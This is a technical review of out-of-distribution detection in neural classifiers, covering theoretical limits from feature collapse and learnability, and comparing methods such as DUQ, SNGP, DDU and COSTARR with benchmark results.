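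Rashid and colleagues remove the effect altogether by adding a class for novel inputs and computing its logit from the squares of the features, with weights that must be positive. The other logits grow only in proportion to the features, so the added logit eventually overtakes them. They prove that no original class can then approach a probability of 1 far from the data, and that in ReLU networks the added class becomes the most probable along almost every ray. An added class with an ordinary logit has no such guarantee, because another class's logit may grow faster.

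In the one-dimensional example, let the added logit be x² − 5, where the 5 is an arbitrary choice:

| x | Confidence with two classes | Same class, with the added class present | Added class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 87.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 99.75% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 10 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The proof covers only the limit of infinite distance from the training data. At ordinary distances, the effect of the added class depends on what the network learns about it, and Rashid and colleagues train that class on a separate collection of novel images.

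They also note that some networks do not have this problem. Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, rescales the values in a layer so that later values, including the logits, stay within bounds. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, does not guarantee this for novel inputs. But bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With two classes, for example, a logit that is 10 higher than the other gives 99.995% confidence.

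None of this helps with the white dog, whose photograph has ordinary pixel values.

### What a detector cannot recover

A detector that sees only an input's representation cannot distinguish two inputs with the same representation. Let f(x) be the representation of an input x and s the rule that turns a representation into a novelty score. If f(x) = f(x′), then s(f(x)) = s(f(x′)), no matter how s works or how much data its designers had. A detector that makes random choices must flag both inputs with the same probability. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) express the same limit in terms of information in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* A representation that shares no information with the detection task cannot reduce a detector's uncertainty about that task.

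The classifier's last layer also takes f(x) as input, so the two inputs get the same label with the same confidence. If their right labels differ, as with the white dog and a white cat, the network must mislabel at least one of them, and the detector can't flag the dog without also flagging the cat. The collapse doesn't harm classification when the two inputs have the same right label.

The argument extends from pairs of inputs to whole populations. Suppose that 40% of novel inputs have representations distributed exactly like those of familiar inputs, and that the other 60% are fully separate. A detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs must also flag 5% of the overlapping novel ones, which amounts to 2% of all novel inputs. If it catches every one of the separate inputs, that adds 60%, so it catches at most 62%. In general, if a share q of novel inputs overlaps in this way and the false-alarm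 rate is a, then

share caught ≤ (1 − q) + q · a

| Overlapping share q | Most that a detector can catch at 5% false alarms | Lowest possible FPR@95 | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 40% | 62% | 38% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 33.5% | 66.5% | 0.65 |
| 100% | 5% | 95% | 0.50 |

A stricter threshold helps little, because with 40% overlap, a detector must flag at least 75% of familiar inputs to catch 90% of novel ones.

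The bound applies to whatever values a detector uses as input. An ensemble uses several representations, so an input is certain to go undetected only if those representations, taken together, look familiar. A detector that uses earlier layers may detect information that is missing from the last layer.

In a real network, two different photographs will rarely have exactly the same values for several hundred features. If their features are close, the bound still holds approximately for any score that changes gradually. When the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, two representations at distance d get scores that differ by at most L · d. A more sensitive rule could exploit tiny differences, but its designers would have to know which of them indicate novelty, and they can't learn that from familiar examples alone. The argument also gives no estimate of q, which depends on what information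 the network retains after training.

### Features that training leaves out

Jacobsen and colleagues showed that ordinary training gives a network no reason to use more evidence than it needs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that training actively removes some of the extra evidence. They consider classifiers trained on a single domain, such as chest X-rays or satellite photographs. In an X-ray, the class features (x_y) distinguish one disease from another, while the domain features (x_d) mark the picture as an X-ray. The domain features don't help to tell diseases apart, but a detector would need them to recognise that a handwritten digit isn't an X-ray.

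The theorem describes training as a trade-off called the information bottleneck, in which the representation z minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

As before, I stands for information, here in bits, and y for the label. The formula penalises information about the image and rewards information about the label, with β setting the balance. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The domain features and the class features are statistically independent.
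- The class features determine the label.
- The image determines z, which keeps all the information about the label and minimises the formula among representations that do so (full compression).

It follows that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the representation contains no information about the domain features.

Yang and colleagues prove this by ruling out the alternatives one by one, but there is a shorter route. Write H(z) for the number of bits needed to describe z. Since z keeps everything about the label, the second term of the formula is fixed, and since the image determines z, the first term is simply H(z). Training therefore looks for the smallest H(z), and

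H(z) = I(z; x_y) + H(z | x_y) ≥ H(y) + H(z | x_y)

The last term is the number of bits of z that the class features don't determine. H(z) can reach its minimum, H(y), only when that term is zero. z then depends only on the class features, which are independent of the domain features. With two equally common diseases, for example, one bit is enough to identify the disease. A representation that also recorded an independent yes-or-no property of the picture would need a second bit, which wouldn't help predict the disease.

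The argument is valid, but each step from it to a real network is open to question. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which has no explicit penalty on I(x; z), and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur. For partial compression they use Fano's inequality, which relates information to unavoidable error. When an input is equally likely to come from inside or outside the domain, a detector with error rate e must satisfy

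−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

where I is the information in the representation about which of the two it is. With 0.1 bits, the detector is wrong at least 32% of the time, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%. Losing most of the information is therefore nearly as bad as losing all of it.

Yang and colleagues infer the information from how well detectors perform rather than measuring it directly. Good performance proves that the information is present, but poor performance may only mean that the detector failed to use it. In their tests on ordinary classifiers, different detectors missed between 16% and 48% of images from other domains on average, whereas full collapse would mean missing 95%. By the bound above, a miss rate of 16% means that at most about 17% of those images overlapped completely with familiar ones. The collapse was therefore partial, and some detectors used the remaining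 information much better than others.

The theorem also does not cover novel inputs. All its quantities refer to training images, which in the example are all X-rays. Two networks could treat all X-rays identically, yet one might place a handwritten digit among the X-rays and the other might place it far from them. The theorem's quantities would be the same for both networks. The theorem makes collapse plausible for novel inputs but does not prove it.

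The same gap appears in the white dog example. A dog's nose is not independent of its class, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The counting argument still applies, because one bit is enough to separate the training dogs from the training cats, but either the nose or the coat can supply that bit. Compression explains why a network might keep only one of these features, but it doesn't predict which one.

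To restore the missing information, Yang and colleagues check each image with a second network, trained on a wide variety of pictures.

### Detectors trained without labels

Some detectors use a network trained without class labels on a substitute task, such as working out how far a picture has been rotated or recognising that two altered images come from the same photograph. This avoids the cost of labelling, and nothing in the training particularly favours discarding domain features. However, Yang, Yu and Desell show that the network may discard information about the class instead.

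Their theorem on "label blindness" uses the same mathematics with the roles changed. The image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The substitute task depends only on x₁, and the labels users care about depend only on x₂. Under full compression, the representation contains no information about x₂, and hence none about the labels.

Suppose the substitute task needs only the identity of a face, but the detector should flag unfamiliar facial expressions. Yang, Yu and Desell prove a lemma implying that, if identity and expression are independent, training only on happy and sad faces won't make an angry face stand out. Selecting photographs by expression doesn't change the mix of identities, so angry faces have exactly the same distribution of representations as happy and sad ones. This is the bottom row of the table of bounds, with q = 100%, where no detector can beat guessing.

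Complete independence is rare in practice, but Fano's inequality again covers near independence. In tests on facial expressions, detectors built on two such networks did about as well as guessing. The theorem allows for success in other settings. A handwritten digit differs from a face in far more than expression, so a detector that is blind to expressions may still flag it. A detector trained without labels can also work on near novelty when its substitute task happens to require the same features as the labels. Developers can't count on this, because any representation that compresses the image will be blind to some possible set of labels.

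Yang, Yu and Desell prove that the risk of meeting an unseen class that otherwise looks familiar is never zero, because a finite random sample may miss a class. This result is weak on its own, since the risk can be tiny. With two equally common classes and 20 training examples, the chance that the next input belongs to an unseen class is about one in a million. They also make a stronger, practical argument that nobody can sample from the future. A collection of medical images made today, for example, cannot include a disease that appears next year.

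### When detection can be learned

Both information theorems assume a particular kind of training. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any method could learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone.

Let α be the share of novel inputs that the system will meet. Leaving aside confusion among the known classes, the error rate of a detector, its risk, is

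R(α) = (1 − α) · (share of familiar inputs flagged) + α · (share of novel inputs accepted)

Detection is learnable if some method approaches the best available detector as its training examples increase. The method must do so at a guaranteed rate for every permitted pair of familiar and novel distributions, and for every α, because nobody knows α in advance.

Overlap makes this impossible. In the earlier case, where 40% of novel inputs look exactly like familiar ones, a detector that accepts those inputs and flags the rest has a risk of 0.4α. One that flags everything has a risk of 1 − α, which is lower once α passes about 0.71. The lowest achievable risk, plotted against α, therefore bends at that point. A method that has seen only familiar examples must choose a detector without knowing α, and the risk of any one detector is a straight line, so no single choice achieves the lowest risk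 at every α. Fang and colleagues use this to derive a necessary condition for learnability, which is that the lowest achievable risk must be a straight line.

"Not learnable" here means only that no method can match the best detector in every circumstance. A detector can still be useful in most of them. The one that accepts the overlapping inputs is the best possible whenever fewer than 71% of inputs are novel, and it catches 60% of the novel ones.

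Detection can still be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors with limited flexibility, such as those built from a network of fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove it without restricting the detectors, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Detection is difficult because any finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps. An input in a gap may be a familiar kind that has not come up yet or a novel kind, and the examples are consistent with both.

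Garov and Chaudhuri also relax what counts as learning. Fang and colleagues require a number of examples, fixed in advance, that suffices for every permitted case. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider methods that decide for themselves when they have seen enough. More of the answers then turn positive:

| What the designer may assume | Can a method learn to detect novelty? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs don't overlap | Not in general |
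| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and either kind has a suitably smooth density | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a density | Yes, but with no number of examples fixed in advance |

A fixed number of examples is enough if the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size and either the distance is known or the density is smooth.

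When novel inputs lie at least τ from familiar ones, a detector can accept any input less than τ from some training example and flag everything else. It never misses a novel input, because none comes that close, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. This is essentially nearest-neighbour detection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of their earlier paper, Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that Sun and colleagues' score is reliable for far novelty, given enough data and a bounded space.

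"Enough" examples can be a very large number. If each example covers a cell one-tenth as wide as the range of each feature, it takes 100 examples to cover two features and ten billion to cover ten. The same concern applies to another of their positive results. For non-overlapping inputs and standard fully connected networks, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, provided that the network is large enough. Digital images meet this condition, but a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. The theorem guarantees eventual success as the amount of data grows, but this may not help with any realistic amount.

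Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and novel inputs. That gap has to exist in the representation the detector uses, and a representation that keeps only colour leaves no gap between the white dog and the white cats. Novel inputs that closely resemble familiar ones may overlap with them even before a network discards any information, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detection can be learned in such cases.

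## Experiments on feature collapse and reliance on familiar features

The proofs do not show how much of the difference between familiar and novel inputs a trained network keeps in its representations. Some researchers have changed the training so that networks keep more information, then checked whether detection improves. Others have measured what the representations of ordinary networks still contain and which features drive the novelty scores.

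### Why training discards information

To recognise a cat in any pose and any light, a network must give similar representations to very different photographs. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, count this ability among the strengths of neural networks and treat feature collapse as its side effect. No later layer can restore what an earlier one has dropped. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the values in successive layers, then

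H(x) ≥ H(z₁) ≥ H(z₂) ≥ …

where H is entropy, here a measure of how much information each layer holds. Postels and colleagues found that scores computed from early layers flagged new inputs more readily than scores from late layers. That is not always an advantage, because early layers also hold detail that has no bearing on the label.

Some training objectives reward collapse more directly. Deep kernel learning attaches a Gaussian process to a network. The Gaussian process predicts from similar training examples and becomes less certain as an input moves away from them, so it should detect novel inputs well. It measures similarity with a kernel, a function that equals 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In practice, its uncertainty estimates are often poor. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort,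 Smith and colleagues, 2021) traces this to the training objective.

The objective combines a term for how well the model fits the data with a complexity penalty,

log |K + σ²I|

Here K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples, σ² is the noise level, I is the identity matrix and the bars denote a determinant. Late in training the fit term approaches a constant, so only a lower penalty can improve the objective. For two training examples with kernel value k, the determinant is (1 + σ²)² − k². With σ² = 0.1, it is 1.21 when the examples are far apart (k = 0) and 0.21 when their representations coincide (k = 1). The penalty drops from 0.19 to −1.56, so training pushes the two representations together.

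The penalty involves only training examples and does not directly determine where the network maps novel inputs. But a network that squeezes its training data together can easily squeeze other inputs together too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane and then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and one point from an unrelated region landed on top of a training class.

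### Networks that preserve distances

The usual remedy is to require that distances between representations stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs. This is called a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖, with a > 0

The lower bound rules out complete collapse, because it prevents two different inputs from sharing a representation. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the representation. The upper bound alone is not enough, since a network that gave every input the same representation would satisfy it.

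Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, gave feature collapse its name and proposed a method called DUQ. It replaces softmax with one learned centre per class and uses the distance to the nearest centre as the novelty score. To discourage collapse, training adds a gradient penalty,

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σₖ Kₖ‖² − 1)²

where Kₖ measures closeness to the centre of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum changes as the input changes. The penalty therefore grows when the network is too sensitive to its input and also when it is not sensitive enough. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why this works speculative. At each image, the penalty controls sensitivity in only one direction, and a small CIFAR-10 photograph, with 3,072 pixel values, can change in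 3,072 independent directions.

They trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the novel images. The penalty raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. An ordinary softmax network reached 0.906, which means that much of the improvement only made up for a weakness in DUQ itself. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.933. When they trained on pictures of clothing and used handwritten digits as the novel images, DUQ scored 0.955 and softmax only 0.843. DUQ still scored 0.948 without the penalty, so nearly all of its advantage over softmax came from its class centres and the training that goes with them.

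DUQ also proved hard to train on larger problems. Three groups failed to get good results with it on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) attributes the failure to the gradient penalty, which it replaces. Another group attributes it to unstable class centres, and a third reports that the training objective did not converge.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different method, called SNGP. It uses a residual network, in which each block adds a correction g(z) to its input z. If each block's corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between those inputs, with α below 1, then n blocks together preserve at least (1 − α)ⁿ of the original distance. To limit α, SNGP applies spectral normalisation,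 which scales down a layer's weights whenever they could stretch a distance by more than a set factor. SNGP also replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process.

Liu and colleagues tested each change separately. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a score ranks novel inputs above familiar ones (1 is perfect). The last column is for a language model that sorted chatbot requests into 150 known services and had to reject requests for anything else.

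| Network | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 | Trained on CIFAR-100, tested on CIFAR-10 | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.835 | 0.745 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.859 | 0.745 | 0.733 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.887 | 0.746 | 0.831 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.905 | 0.801 | 0.880 |

Spectral normalisation had little effect by itself but helped in all three tests when the last layer measured distance. This fits the idea that preserving information helps only if the score depends on it.

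The mathematical guarantee is too weak to explain the improvement. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, it allows distances to shrink to 1/4,096 of their original size. It also requires a limit below 1, but Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit in their own method to 3 because lower values reduced accuracy. They also acknowledge that layers which reduce an image's resolution break the constraint. Their network turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features. Any continuous function that does this gives some different inputs the same representation, so the network can at best keep realistic images apart.

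Their method, DUE, adds spectral normalisation and residual connections to deep kernel learning. With the same changes, an older version of deep kernel learning rose from an AUROC of 0.498 on house numbers, no better than guessing, to 0.959. But the comparison also switched from VGG-19, a network without residual connections, to a Wide ResNet. An ordinary Wide ResNet with softmax scored 0.932, so spectral normalisation may account for only a small part of the rise.

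*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) simplified the approach further. Its method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian to the representations of each class and flags inputs whose representations fall where the combined density is low. The table compares the AUROC that the DUE and DDU papers report for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

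| Method | House numbers, DUE paper | House numbers, DDU paper | CIFAR-100, DDU paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DUE | 0.958 | – | – |
| DDU | – | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DUQ and SNGP did slightly better than softmax on house numbers in one paper and slightly worse in the other. DDU improved on softmax by more, but its advantage was only about 0.02 on CIFAR-100, whose images are more similar to the training data.

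Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU on ImageNet-O, a set of images from unseen classes chosen because an ordinary classifier labels them with high confidence, which makes it a direct test on confident errors. With a ResNet-50, softmax scored 0.507 and DDU scored 0.594. DDU's score rose to 0.632 with a larger network but was only 0.517 with VGG-16, which has no residual connections. The constraint seems to help here, but even with the larger network, DDU ranks more than a third of novel-familiar pairs in the wrong order.

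These methods remain in use. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, teaches DUQ with its gradient penalty, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one network. That ranking is a reviewer's judgment, not the result of a new test.

### Distances in pixels and differences that matter

Spectral normalisation limits how much the network stretches ordinary geometric distance, which for images is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. This distance is a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. Brightening every pixel value in a CIFAR-sized photograph by 10, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, moves the photograph a distance of about 554. Changing a 4 by 4 pixel patch on an animal's nose by 50 in each colour moves it only about 346, although the nose may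 be what separates a dog from a cat. A network that preserved distances perfectly would keep the change to the nose in its representation, but would give more weight to the change in brightness.

Liu and colleagues argue that the constraint usually preserves meaningful distances. In their view, the upper bound makes the network less sensitive to meaningless changes in pixels, and the lower bound stops it from ignoring meaningful changes in content. But the bounds do not distinguish between the two kinds of change. The network would have to learn that distinction from the training labels, which reflect only the differences that mattered among familiar images.

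Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simple example. A model is trained on two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both usually within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive. The model then receives the input (1, 1000). Such an extreme x₂ should be flagged if the numbers are medical measurements, but it should be ignored if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data are the same in both cases, so deciding whether to flag the input requires knowing what the numbers mean.

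In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether these methods give higher uncertainty to inputs that the network gets wrong. They corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs in 15 ways, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. They also trained a network to label every pixel of midday street scenes from a driving simulator, then tested it on scenes with the sun below the horizon and rain added. In this table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one.

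| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.467 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.863 |

DDU did worse than plain softmax in both tests and slightly worse than guessing in the simulator. SNGP beat softmax on the corrupted photographs but only matched it on driving. Postels and colleagues suggest that much of what a representation contains is unrelated to whether the answer is right. For example, a street at dusk has an unusual representation, so a density score indicates high uncertainty even where the network labels the road correctly.

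This is consistent with DDU's good results on house numbers, where every novel image belonged to an unseen class, so flagging anything unusual was the right policy. In the simulator, the classes stayed the same and much of the novelty was harmless. A user who faces both kinds of change needs a detector that tells them apart, which distance alone does not do. Strengthening the distance constraint did not reliably help either. Postels and colleagues varied the constraint's strength for four methods, and only one clearly benefited. That method trains the network to reconstruct its input instead of preserving distances.

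### What single-domain classifiers keep

The theorem on domain feature collapse predicts that a classifier trained on a single domain loses the information that identifies an image as part of that domain. Yang and colleagues tested this with 11 image collections, including butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue and satellite images. They held out a third of the classes in each collection as novel inputs from the same domain, and used digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays as novel inputs from other domains. They repeated every experiment five times with different classes held out.

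The table gives average FPR@95 for a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned on each collection. It leaves out a collection of rocks, which they treat as an outlier.

| Score | Novel classes from the same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |

A butterfly classifier should easily flag a handwritten digit as novel, so a miss rate of 38.9% is poor. It is still far below the 95% expected if the features had collapsed completely. Part of the miss rate comes from the score rather than from lost information, since all four scores come from the same network and Mahalanobis distance misses fewer than half as many out-of-domain images as softmax confidence.

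This is clearer in individual collections. For a classifier of colon tissue, softmax confidence missed 96.1% of texture images, which is no better than guessing, while Mahalanobis distance missed 13.2% of them. (The paper's abstract gives a miss rate of 53% for handwritten digits, but the detailed results give 38.2% for digits and 53% as the average over all the out-of-domain sets.) For a classifier of kidney tissue, softmax confidence missed 76.6% of images from other domains and Mahalanobis distance missed 3.8%, so at most 4% of those images can have had representations distributed exactly like those of familiar images.

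Some of the information that survived fine-tuning may come from the ResNet-50's starting weights, which were trained on ImageNet, a dataset covering many kinds of picture. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. With that network, Mahalanobis distance missed 34.7% of out-of-domain images, about twice as many as with the fine-tuned network. The network trained from scratch also had a different training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

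Every score had more trouble detecting in-domain novelty. Mahalanobis distance, which had separated kidney tissue well from other domains, missed 91.4% of the unseen types of kidney tissue, close to the rate for guessing. These misses are more dangerous, since a tissue classifier is far more likely to receive an unseen type of tissue than a house number. The result does not show whether the network had dropped the relevant details or the score failed to use them. A second network trained on varied pictures fixes most of the out-of-domain errors but not the in-domain ones.

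### Missing features and new features

Even when a representation differs between familiar and novel inputs, the difference may not reflect what is new about the novel ones. In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer argued that detectors using the maximum logit respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all to the presence of new ones. They called this the familiarity hypothesis. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs has features for fur and ears. A photograph of a truck activates few of them, so every logit is low and the detector flags the photograph, even if nothing in the network responds to wheels.

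To test this, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, dogs and trains, and used seven others, including cats, cars and sofas, as novel classes. They then blurred the object in each familiar image and left the background sharp. They call a feature a presence feature if its activity falls when the object is blurred, since it must respond to something on the object, and an absence feature if its activity rises.

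For each of 857 novel images, Dietterich and Guyer compared each feature's contribution to the logit with its average contribution for familiar images. For the image the detector ranked most novel, the logit was about 7.5 below the familiar average. Presence features with positive weights, which normally count in favour of the class, accounted for 6.2 of this gap, and absence features with negative weights accounted for another 1.1. The other two types of feature, which might have lowered the logit in response to something unfamiliar on the object, contributed almost nothing to the gap.

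Positive presence features also explained nearly all the variation between images. In the novel images that the detector ranked as most familiar, these features were more active than in an average familiar image, so they gave the network plenty of evidence for a known class even though the object belonged to none.

They also made three predictions:

- **The maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance**, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. It did so on all five datasets they tried. With six CIFAR-10 classes as familiar and the other four as novel, AUROC was 0.883 against 0.597.
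- **Hiding a familiar object should make it look novel.** When they blurred the objects in familiar images, AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540.
- **Training on extra classes should improve detection**, because it produces more specific features. They used ten CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and ten as novel. Adding the other 80 to the training raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, although the score still used only the logits of the ten familiar classes.

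These tests differ in how much they support the hypothesis. The result for Mahalanobis distance does not hold generally. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Mahalanobis distance did about as well as softmax confidence on unseen classes from the same domain and much better on other domains. The occlusion result fits the hypothesis, but a detector that responded to new features might behave the same way, because a large blurred patch is itself new. The analysis of individual features is more direct evidence, though it comes from one classifier.

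Training with extra classes gives a large gain for near novelty, plausibly because it makes features more selective. After ordinary training, most features were active on 30% to 50% of familiar images. With the extra classes, many were active on a smaller share, and a few responded to almost none. Yet novel objects still activated fewer features than familiar ones, so the improved detector apparently still relied on the absence of familiar features. The improvement also required labelled images of 80 classes that were not in the original training set.

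The hypothesis implies a failure that Dietterich and Guyer describe but did not test. If an image contains a familiar object and a novel one, the familiar object activates all its usual features, the maximum logit stays high, and the detector accepts the image. For example, the detector would accept a road scene with an unknown vehicle because the scene also contains an ordinary car. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately, but this works only if the system locates the unknown vehicle. The white dog is a similar case with only one object. Its coat supplies the familiar feature that the colour-only network relies on, and there is no missing feature to detect.

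### Information that the last layer attenuates

Dietterich and Guyer's account concerns logits, which can hide novelty that the representation still shows. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason. Many of the weights that produce a class's logit are close to zero because the features they apply to help recognise other classes. A novel object may activate these features in a way that no member of the class would, but the small weights shrink this evidence until it hardly affects the logit.

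Their detector looks at the features both before and after this weighting. For an input whose highest logit is for class m, it works as follows:

1. Take the representation F and the weights Wₘ of class m, and multiply them feature by feature to get H = F ⊙ Wₘ. The values in H, plus a constant, add up to the logit.
2. Join F and H into one long list and compute its cosine similarity to the average list for correctly classified training images of class m. Rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.
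3. Multiply it by the logit, also rescaled to between 0 and 1. A low product marks the input as novel.

For one ImageNet class, an experiment compared 40 familiar images with the 40 novel images that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were 8.96 for the familiar images and 8.14 for the novel ones, too close to separate the two groups well. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

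They tested COSTARR on five networks trained on ImageNet. The most informative novel images come from NINCO, whose makers took care to exclude anything that belongs to an ImageNet class. They measured accuracy over familiar and novel images together, at a threshold fixed in advance on other images. With a ResNet-50, COSTARR reached 69.3%, softmax confidence 67.5% and the maximum logit 64.1%. With Hiera-H, a more recent network, the figures were 78.8%, 74.4% and 72.3%. The gains were consistent across all five networks but modest, and even with Hiera-H, COSTARR made some kind of error on about a fifth of all the images.

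Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a detector needs both F and H, but their results support this more clearly for the ResNet-50 than for Hiera-H. On a measure that combines correct labelling with rejection of novel images at every threshold, the ResNet-50 scored 0.365 on NINCO with H alone, 0.681 with F alone and 0.699 with the full method. Hiera-H scored 0.807, 0.809 and 0.812 respectively. The best earlier method scored 0.784 with Hiera-H, so nearly all of the improvement for that network came from comparing the image with the average for its class, whichever list they used.

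Like Mahalanobis distance on the tissue classifiers, COSTARR can recover evidence that the last layer attenuates, but it can't recover evidence that earlier layers have already removed. H is F multiplied by fixed weights, so it reweights the information in F but adds none.

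## Tests of novelty detectors on unseen classes

When a detector accepts an image from an unseen class, either the representation lacks evidence that the image is novel or the score uses that evidence poorly. Li and colleagues tried to measure how much each problem contributes to the errors of image classifiers.

### Missing evidence and irrelevant features

They took four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and scored images by Mahalanobis distance. The hardest novel images came from ImageNet-OOD, a subset of the larger ImageNet-21K collection that excludes anything belonging to the 1,000 classes. For comparison, they built two references that use the novel images, so they are unavailable to a real detector.

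Li and colleagues used two methods. The first, the Oracle classifier, is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to separate familiar from novel representations. They tested it on held-out images and took its AUROC as the best that any detector could achieve with that representation. The second is Mahalanobis distance with selected features. They found the directions along which the familiar and novel representations vary most, then kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the highest AUROC.

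Writing A for AUROC, the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis detector splits into three parts:

1 − A(all features) = [1 − A(Oracle)] + [A(selected) − A(all features)] + [A(Oracle) − A(selected)]

The brackets are, in order, the error from indistinguishable features, the error from irrelevant features and a remainder. In a made-up example, an AUROC of 0.75 with all features, 0.86 with selected features and 0.90 for the Oracle gives parts of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.04. Irrelevant features add error because the distance sums differences in every direction, so uninformative variation in many directions can hide an informative difference in a few.

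Selecting features raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the two vision transformers (ViTs) it closed nearly the whole gap to the Oracle. But the right selection depends on the novel images. With one of the ViTs, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and wildlife photographs. Two scores designed to discount irrelevant features using only familiar images had little or no benefit for the ViTs.

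Li and colleagues found a starker case of the same weakness in a small experiment. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it photographs of dogs. The network had not needed to tell cats from dogs in training, and its representations of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

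Logit-based scores depend on the same representation, and they also distinguish poorly between novelty and label uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the 1,000 classes, so the classifier is unsure which label to give even though the images are familiar. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures, which received confidence as high as familiar images did. Softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% across the 14 ImageNet models mentioned earlier.

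### Is the Oracle's error irreducible?

Li and colleagues call the Oracle's error irreducible, meaning that no detector using the representation could remove it. The experiment does not show this, because the Oracle is linear. Suppose a representation has a single feature, which is near 0 for familiar images and near −1 or 1, equally often, for novel ones. A linear classifier can only rank images by the feature's value, so its AUROC is 0.5. Mahalanobis distance, which here measures distance from 0, would separate the two groups perfectly and so beat the Oracle.

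This did not happen in their experiments with larger networks, where the best of six detectors always had a lower AUROC than the Oracle. The Oracle is therefore a useful reference in practice. A high Oracle AUROC proves that the representation contains the evidence, but a low one doesn't prove that the evidence is missing, because it may take a nonlinear form. The dog experiment is even weaker proof that information is missing, since it includes a Mahalanobis score and a two-dimensional plot of the features, but no Oracle.

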